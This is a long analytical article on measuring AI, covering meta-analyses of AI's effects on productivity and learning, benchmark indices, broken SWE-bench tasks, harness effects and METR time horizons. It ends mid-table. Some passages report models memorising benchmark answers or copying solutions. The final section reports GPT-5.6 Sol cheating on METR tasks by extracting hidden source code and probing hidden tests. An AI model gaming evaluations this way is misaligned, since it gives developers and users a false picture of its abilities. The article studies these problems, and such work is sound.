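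The average effect on learning, 0.14, also combines two very different results. Students who took the final test without AI did about as well as the control group (−0.06), while students who could use AI during the test did much better (0.76). A leave-one-out check would not have revealed this split, because no single study caused it.

The researchers also added the productivity studies in order of publication and found that the average had settled at a modest gain despite rapid progress in the models. They suggest that the models' raw ability may not be the main driver of productivity. But a running average is slow to show a change. If 15 equally weighted studies average 0.33 and the next one finds 1.0, the new average is only 0.37. Comparing recent studies with older ones in the same setting would test this better.

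### A single trial

One of the 16 effects comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers worked on real issues from their projects, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: about 2% to 39%), although both they and outside experts had expected a speed-up.

That interval covers sampling error within the trial, but not differences across developers, projects or tools. A single trial provides no data for estimating that variation, so an analyst has to assume a value for the spread. Ignoring the spread amounts to assuming it is zero. On the scale of the logarithm of the time ratio, METR's estimate is 0.174 with a standard error of about 0.08, and spreads of 0.2 to 0.3 are ordinary among medical and economic trials.

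If τ is the assumed standard deviation of true effects across trials and the analyst has no prior opinion about the effect, the 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a similar trial is 0.174 ± 1.96 × √(0.08² + 2τ²). The formula includes τ² twice because the true effects in METR's trial and in the next one may both be far from the average.

| Assumed spread | Prediction for a similar trial | Probability that AI slows developers on average |
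|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% to 39% longer | 98% |
| 0.2 | 33% shorter to 112% longer | 79% |
| 0.3 | 49% shorter to 177% longer | 71% |

A slowdown is still more likely than a speedup in every row. But with a realistic spread, the trial is compatible with another group of developers halving their working time or more than doubling it, even with the same AI tools. Developers who report large gains and METR could therefore both be right. The trial is still good evidence about the people and projects in it, and it shows that developers can misjudge their own speed.

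### Looking for the missing studies

None of these methods accounts for unpublished studies. Including such work would help, but only 31% of the meta-analyses that Wu and colleagues examined did so. Reviewers usually look instead for signs in the published results that studies are missing.

The simplest tool for detecting missing studies is a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect size against its standard error. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster, so without bias the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the funnel's lower corners is empty. Egger's test checks whether effect sizes grow with the standard error. Interpreting an empty corner or a positive Egger's test as publication bias assumes that small and large studies would otherwise have the same average effect.

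Trim-and-fill corrects asymmetry in a funnel plot. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side, finds the new centre, then restores those studies and adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side. The method assumes that the plot would be symmetrical if no studies were missing, and that the missing studies are those with the most extreme results on one side.

PET-PEESE fits a line or curve to effect sizes plotted against their standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero to estimate the effect in an infinitely large study. For example, if studies with a standard error of 0.3 average 0.7 and studies with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.3, a straight line gives a corrected effect of 0.1, which is lower than either average. This estimate depends on the same trend continuing beyond the largest study.

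Selection models adjust the pooled effect by modeling which results get published. Suppose a published literature has 20 significant results that average 0.7 and 20 non-significant ones that average 0.1, for a mean of 0.4. If journals publish all significant results but only a quarter of the others, the 20 non-significant results represent 80, and the corrected mean is 0.22. In practice, selection models estimate the publication rates from the data, assuming that selection depends on p-values and that the true effects follow a distribution of known shape, usually normal.

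For the productivity studies, Egger's test found clear asymmetry (p < 0.001), but trim-and-fill added no studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* takes this to suggest that null results are not missing and that the asymmetry may reflect real differences between studies. Such differences are plausible, because laboratory experiments found larger effects and usually have much smaller samples than studies of thousands of code repositories. But trim-and-fill can fail to detect suppressed studies when effects vary this much, so its result is only weak evidence that none are missing. Running Egger's test on the laboratory studies alone would better distinguish the two explanations, although seven studies are too few for a reliable result.

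With Bayesian model averaging, an analyst doesn't have to choose a single correction for publication bias. *Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2023) combines models with and without an effect, heterogeneity and publication bias, and weights each model by its probability given the data. Suppose a model without bias estimates 0.6 and has a probability of 10%, a selection model estimates 0.2 and has a probability of 60%, and a model with no effect has a probability of 30%. The average estimate is 0.18. The result depends on the probabilities the analyst assigns before seeing the data, and on at least one of the models being roughly right. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2025) explains how to run these analyses without programming.

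### Learning with AI after adjustment

In *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, Bartoš and his co-authors first applied a correction for publication bias to the ChatGPT studies that Wang and Fan had pooled in their since-retracted paper. The correction covers all three of Wang and Fan's outcomes, including learning performance, for which they had reported an effect size of 0.867. After adjustment, the effects "greatly diminish" and the evidence for a benefit disappears. This is a weaker finding than evidence that ChatGPT has no benefit. Adjusting for missing studies also cannot fix effect sizes that reviewers copied or calculated wrongly.

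*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) then examined a much larger literature. It pooled 1,840 individual effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses instead of averaging the 67 pooled estimates, and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After adjustment for this bias, the average effect was 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted average, which must therefore have been close to 0.6.

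The 95% credible interval for the adjusted average runs from 0.000 to 0.323. An endpoint at zero is common with this method because it includes models that assume no effect, which put some probability on exactly zero. The prediction interval is far wider, from −1.521 to 1.908. If the effects are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of nearly 0.9, and about four in ten new studies would have a negative true effect.

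In a preprint, Bartoš and colleagues looked for subgroups in which AI consistently helped and found none. Studies published after 2023 did not differ substantially from earlier ones, so the arrival of chatbots has not visibly changed the pattern. They conclude that a positive effect is plausible but that the evidence is "insufficiently diagnostic" to support recommendations for schools. NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* quotes this conclusion.

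The correction lowered the average in the AI studies by about 0.4, which is unusually large. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) surveyed more than 68,000 meta-analyses and estimated an absolute bias of 0.13 standard deviations in psychology, 0.15 in economics and 0.33 in environmental sciences. Research on AI and learning may be exceptionally biased, or the correction may be too strong.

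### Corrections under extreme heterogeneity

The adjustment is doubtful when effects differ as much as these do. A selection model infers missing studies from a shortage of results that just miss significance, compared with what a smooth curve of true effects would produce. If tests taken with AI gave effects near 1 and unaided tests gave effects near 0, the results would have a gap in the middle even if researchers had published everything, and the model could adjust for missing studies that never existed. PET-PEESE can also go wrong if small classroom experiments tend to use narrow tests that produce large effects. Both methods rely on the reported standard errors, which may be incorrect.

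Simulations support some of this concern. Carter and colleagues (2019) compared seven methods, including trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model, on artificial literatures with known true effects. According to a summary by ChatGPT in Replication Index's *Review of “Correcting for Bias in Psychology”* (2025), they tested 432 combinations of effect size, heterogeneity, number of studies, publication bias and questionable research practices. No method was best in every case. The largest between-study spread they simulated was 0.4, less than half the spread among the AI studies, so good results in their tests don't show that a method works on data like these.

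Maier and colleagues report that their model-averaging method "performs well under high heterogeneity". This partly answers the objection, because averaging gives less weight to corrections that fit the data badly. But the claim is general and predates the AI study, and averaging helps little if all the models share a wrong assumption, such as that the true effects are normally distributed.

The width of the prediction interval is more robust than the adjusted average. If we reject the correction, return the average to about 0.6 and keep the same spread, the interval runs from roughly −1.1 to 2.3, and about a quarter of new studies would still have a negative true effect. Some of that spread probably comes from narrow tests, undescribed control groups and miscalculated effect sizes rather than from AI. Without those faults, AI's effects might look much more consistent, but the average could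 move in either direction.

Better statistics can't recover results that researchers never released. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* calls for high-quality, preregistered experiments. A reviewer could then check how many of the registered experiments reported a result, instead of inferring the missing ones from the shape of a funnel plot.

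## Benchmark indices

A benchmark index combines tests that differ in subject, difficulty and scoring rule, whereas a meta-analysis averages many measurements of one kind of effect. Most models also have scores on only some of the tests. The simplest solution is to put the scores on a common scale and average them. Another is to count how often each model beats the others. A more elaborate one is to fit a statistical model that jointly estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark.

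### Averaging the scores

If a model scores sᵢ on benchmark i, its index value is

index = Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − Lᵢ) / (Hᵢ − Lᵢ)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and Lᵢ and Hᵢ are the scores that count as 0 and 1. For percentages, analysts usually set Lᵢ to 0 and Hᵢ to 100, which makes the formula an ordinary weighted mean.

The choice of L and H matters more when a score has no natural limits. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, models earn an Elo rating based largely on comparisons with other models' work. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added the test to its index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about 85 Elo points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the test's weight of 15%, a lead of that size adds about 0.6 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the lead's effect, although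 the official weight would still be 15%.

Multiple-choice tests need a different adjustment, because a model that guesses at random among four options gets about 25% right. The usual correction is

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

where c is the score from guessing, or 1/k with k options. A score of 40% becomes 20% with four options and 33% with ten.

The correction for guessing never changes the order of models on a single benchmark, but it widens the gaps between them. On a four-option test the gaps grow by a third, which has the same effect on the overall ranking as giving that benchmark a third more weight. Suppose model P scores 60% on a four-option test and 40% on an open-answer test, while model Q scores 50% and 51%. Q leads on the raw average, by 50.5 to 50, but P leads after the correction, by 43.3 to 42.2.

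The formula assumes that a model guesses when it is unsure of the answer. A model that answers 20% of the questions correctly and leaves the rest blank because it is unsure gets a corrected score of −7%, below the 0% expected from random guessing.

### Counting wins

The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the benchmarks. With M models and B benchmarks,

win rate = (1/B) · Σ (models beaten on benchmark i) / (M − 1)

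and a tie counts as half a win. In this invented example, the other models in the pool decide whether A or B comes out ahead:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average score | Win rate, all four | Win rate, A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 52 | 30 | 48.0 | 6/9 | 2/3 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 90 | 66.7 | 7/9 | 1/3 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 80 | 50.0 | 4/9 | |
| D | 20 | 10 | 70 | 33.3 | 1/9 | |

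With all four models in the pool, B wins 7/9 of its comparisons and A wins 6/9. Without C and D, A leads by 2/3 to 1/3, even though A's and B's results on the tasks are unchanged. A beats B narrowly on two tasks and loses badly on task 3. When C and D are present, A loses three comparisons on task 3 instead of one, while B still loses only one on each of the other two tasks.

C and D rank directly below B on every task, so they could be two weaker versions of B. A developer could therefore put B in first place just by submitting them. Even without such tactics, win rates from different dates are hard to compare because the pool of models will have changed.

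B's lead on the average score, 66.7 to 48.0, is independent of C and D only while L and H are fixed. If an analyst sets L and H to the lowest and highest scores in the pool, and the pool contains only A and B, each model gets a 1 for a win and a 0 for a loss. Their averages then equal their win rates, and A leads 2/3 to 1/3. With all four models in the pool, B leads 0.97 to 0.67.

Win rates are still useful when scores have no common unit, because nobody has to decide how many Elo points equal one percentage point. However, A's 2-point win on task 1 counts as much as B's 60-point win on task 3.

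### Fitting ability and difficulty

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from a fitted model, adapted from the statistics of school exams, where students often sit different papers. It has one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

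*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fits the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks despite the missing scores.

Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 73%, which puts Y 10 points above X on the index. On a hard benchmark Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z 10 points above Y. Z is therefore 20 points above X, though X and Z were never run on the same benchmark.

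Now someone tests a fourth model, W, which scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. W's results put the benchmarks only 10 points apart in difficulty, whereas Y's put them 20 apart. A fit that gives both models equal influence puts them 15 apart, so Z drops from 20 to 15 points above X, even though neither X nor Z has a new result. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives this joint fitting as the reason a model's value can shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed.

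The choice of scale can also change old values. The equation depends only on the slope multiplied by the difference between C and D, so Epoch has to choose a starting point and a unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose a third model is halfway between them, at 140. If new results widened GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 10% on the underlying scale but left the third model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged, the third model would fall to 139.1.

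Difficulty estimates are least settled for new, hard benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit probably overestimates their difficulty, since few models have done well on them yet. If later results lower the estimates, earlier models that got credit for a modest score on a very hard test should lose some of that credit.

### Weights that nobody chose

Epoch AI does not assign weights to benchmarks, but its fit weights them implicitly. For a model scoring near 50%, an error of 10 percentage points corresponds to about 5 index points of capability on WeirdML but only about 1.9 on ARC-AGI. Weighting each benchmark by its precision, as in a meta-analysis, would therefore count ARC-AGI nearly seven times as much as WeirdML. A benchmark counts for very little when a model scores close to 0% or 100% on it.

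This is a sensible way to tell models apart, but a steep slope means only that a benchmark's scores rise quickly over a narrow range of capability, not that the benchmark is important. An employer who wants help with machine-learning code may care more about WeirdML than about ARC-AGI's visual puzzles.

The number of benchmarks on a subject also affects that subject's weight in an index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. The paper's collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so those subjects influence its index more than many kinds of office work do.

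A single capability number also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Even so, the number predicted most scores well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

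Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. These steps don't help if a developer has tuned a model to do well on a particular test, and Epoch acknowledges that the index may overestimate such models.

### A new version of the index

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest score on that version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It scored 51 on version 4.3, released the following month. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which models' scores were so high that they had stopped improving, and added or upgraded several harder tests. A score of 90% on a benchmark with 10% of the weight adds 9 points to the index,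 whereas Astra's score of 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a new test with the same weight, added only 3.3.

The gaps between models also changed, so the effect was not a harmless 12-point drop for every model. On version 4.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first, followed by Astra, which was 4 points ahead of Sol. On version 4.3, released the same month, Fable and Astra tied at 53, and Astra's lead over Sol grew to 6 points. The main differences between the versions were an upgrade to Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and a new test of business software called AutomationBench-AA. Together, these two tests had 15% of the weight.

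On the new Terminal-Bench, Astra scored 59.1%, Fable 52.0% and Sol 39.9%. The test has a 10% weight in the index, so it put Astra 0.7 index points ahead of Fable and 1.9 ahead of Sol. Fable made up the difference on other tests, including AA-Briefcase. Whether Astra or Fable ranks first can therefore depend on how much weight command-line work gets relative to simulated business projects.

An index value also depends on the scoring rule. On AutomationBench-AA, Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis uses the partial-credit score in its index. Using the stricter score instead would lower Astra's index value by about 1.3 points and other models' values by different amounts.

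Even a minor update to an index can matter when models score close together. Version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index changed only the AI systems that grade some answers and the edition of one benchmark. Artificial Analysis reports that most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. On version 4.3, the top three models were only 2 points apart.

Artificial Analysis has good reasons to revise the index. For example, a test can no longer distinguish the leading models once they all score above 90% on it. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1, it also recalculated its published results so that readers of its website would not compare scores from different versions. Someone can still make that mistake by comparing a 63 from an August article with a 51 from September. Adding 12 points to every later score would not fix this, because the adjustment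 differs between models.

The revisions also increased the weight of tests with private questions or answers, from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. This makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers, but also harder for outsiders to look for bad questions. Audits of public coding benchmarks suggest that there may be many of them.

### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and solves it if its change passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair problems from an older collection. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

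OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In one case, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name, so a model that fixes the problem correctly under another name fails.

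OpenAI's audit confirmed faults in about 82 problems, which is 59.4% of the 138 it examined and 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that o3 struggled with. The true share may still be higher than 16%, since the audit left out the other 362 problems. We would expect to find tests that accept wrong solutions among those, because such tests make a problem look easy.

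If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, the highest score a model could reach would be 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. Its written reasoning on one of them included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not specify. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and for some problems all three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text word for word. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

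OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, which falls between those two counts.

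The top score is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the lower count of faults, and 482 by the engineers' higher count. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers identified this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The model might have passed some of the others by guessing unstated requirements correctly or by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

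OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. But both audits count against its own earlier judgement, and because the tasks are public, others can check its examples.

Impossible tasks distort an average less than they distort a fitted index. Suppose that 30% of the tasks on a benchmark are impossible and that two models solve 80% and 95% of the rest. They score 56% and 66.5%, so the gap between their averages is 10.5 points instead of 15. In Epoch's equation, with the slope held constant, the estimated gap in capability shrinks by about 70%, because a percentage point near the top of the scale represents more capability than one in the middle. If the slope is fitted too, it will be shallower, which partly offsets this effect. The better model stays ahead on both the average and the index unless the weaker model passes more of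 the impossible tasks, for instance because it has memorised the answers.

### One model with two scores

The score can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

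With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which are features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
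| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement but leaves more than a third of the benchmark unsolved.

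OpenAI had objected to the Standard approach before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games, so the two settings closed most of the gap between Sol and the average tester. It argues that its products use these settings, and that a test without them measures performance under a restriction that customers never encounter.

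ARC Prize replies that a minimal harness lets it compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with such a harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores. For a customer choosing between products, OpenAI's argument is stronger, provided that every company's model gets the harness that suits it best. A researcher who wants to know how much of an improvement comes from the model itself needs the Standard score.

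An index has to use one score or the other. In an average that gave ARC-AGI-3 a weight of 10%, the choice of harness would change Astra's result by 3.7 points, more than the 3 points between first and fourth place on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the highest score when a model had results from several evaluation setups. That rule is simple, but it favours models tested in many setups, since each extra setup is another chance of a high score.

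### How much to trust a ranking

Epoch publishes a 90% interval with each value, which helps readers see which differences are meaningful. Epoch AI gives these values for three reasoning models released within about four months:

| Model | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

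The intervals for o1 and o3 don't overlap, so we can be fairly confident that o3 is stronger than o1 on these benchmarks. Gemini's interval overlaps both of the others, so its place between them is much less certain. The intervals don't account for how the benchmarks were chosen, and they wouldn't show whether the collection happened to suit one company's models.

The group of leading models can change less from one benchmark to another than the models' scores do. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) found that the top four models on SWE-bench Verified also led on the new benchmark, with far lower scores. This is mildly reassuring, but both benchmarks use tasks from open-source projects and have similar faults. A benchmark based on a different kind of work would be a harder test of whether the same models still lead.

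An index can also compare models released years apart, which no single benchmark can do. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks typically reach their ceiling within one to three years. GPT-4 and much weaker models might all score close to zero on a hard mathematics test, while the best models of several recent years might all score close to 100% on an old test of common sense. Comparing models across years therefore requires linking different tests in some way, and a fitted statistical model at least makes the assumptions behind the links explicit.

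Combining tests also reduces random error. If nine equally weighted benchmarks each have an independent error of 3 points, their average has an error of 1 point. Averaging does not reduce errors that all nine share. For example, an index of English-language tests will be a poor guide to how well a model works in Hindi, however many tests it includes.

The best evidence for a general index is that it can predict results that were not used to build it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used its capability values to predict the length of software task that each model could complete, as measured by METR. It fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models, and on the rest, the relationship explained 85% of the variation. The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. Six of them explained more than the index did, but each of those comparisons used at most 13 models.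 Nobody can repeat this check cleanly with the current index, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the index's inputs.

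## Time horizons and their trend

A benchmark index has no natural unit, so a rise of five points means little to anyone who hasn't studied the scale. METR's time horizon is measured in hours. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks that METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of completing.

In notes published by METR (2026) in January, one of the method's main authors explained that the time horizon measures the human labour a task requires, not how long an AI system can work independently. When AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. The same author thinks that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

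### From attempts to a trend line

The method starts with human completion times. Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long.

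The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, p is the model's probability of success, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family of similar problems, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

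The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

h_p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β), and therefore h₈₀ = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These horizons imply a slope of about 0.8, and the curve with that slope predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on about 66% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 27% at eight-hour tasks.

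The last step is a straight line through the frontier models' horizons on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ h = a + b·d

where d is the release date in days. The doubling time T is 1/b days, and horizons grow by a factor of 2^(365/T) a year.

### A handful of long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the live chart, has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For a model near that limit, the point where its success curve crosses 50% depends on a few results and on the curve's assumed shape.

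The January 2026 release of version 1.1 shows how much changing the tasks can change the measured horizons. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. It also moved to new testing software, which had a relatively small effect. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to that of the original GPT-4 rose from 54 on the old suite to 91 on the new one.

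METR computes its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so the intervals account for the choice of tasks. The interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. GPT-5's is 117 to 480 minutes, so the two overlap for most of their length. The models may still be distinguishable, because METR resamples separately for each model although both attempted the same tasks. An auditor can compare two models better by drawing many samples of tasks, computing both horizons from each sample, and looking at how their ratio varies.

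A few tasks can also greatly change an estimate. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 of its 228 tasks that it has published (METR, 2026). Most 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This drop came almost entirely from machine-learning research tasks in the RE-Bench collection. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

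Training on the public tasks could produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR also points out that the public tasks involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. If that explains the pattern, excluding these tasks removes real evidence of ability, but including them gives optimisation a lot of influence over the time horizon.

The team could have made more tasks. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of the original paper writes that time horizons are easy to interpret but use data inefficiently, and that the team made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Those error bars were for the models of early 2025, and by February 2026, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

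### Estimated human times

In January 2026, METR's expanded task suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. For the other 26, METR had either failed to get anyone to attempt the task or had no successful attempt to time. A researcher estimates the length of such tasks, sometimes after consulting an expert. The expansion more than doubled the number of long tasks, from 14 to 31, while the number with measured times fell from 6 to 5.

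METR checked this kind of estimate on tasks that people later completed, and about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore easily take 3 hours or 48. Measured times are noisy too, with 80% of individual attempts within a factor of about three.

These errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. To test this, METR treated every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which cut recent models' horizons by 10–15%. It also added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

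Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect. If three people attempt a task and only the fastest finishes, the recorded time makes the task look easier than it is. In an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The two corrections are similar in size, so it isn't clear whether the published values are too high or too low.

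The people METR times know little about the project beforehand. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would be faster, so the same model would have a shorter horizon if METR timed such people.

### The shape of the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalized steep slopes. This made every curve slightly too shallow, which raised the strongest models' 50% horizons and lowered the weakest models'. Removing the penalty cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. METR's January table of doubling times predates the correction, but the effect on the trend is small. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart. The doubling time between them would therefore lengthen by about 5%, or slightly more because GPT-4's horizon would also rise.

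Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which can raise their estimated time horizons. The logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, and this moves the 50% crossing towards longer tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

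METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the results. The one that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for all models. Under that fit, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Success assumed on all tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
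| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is a stress test because it uses altered data, but the others are reasonable analyses of the same model. Reasonable alternatives generally stay within METR's wide confidence intervals, but most fall on the same side of the published estimate, so it would be a mistake to treat 12 hours as the middle of the plausible range. Opus 4.6 was also the most sensitive model METR examined, because it was closest to the edge of the suite.

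### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

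| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
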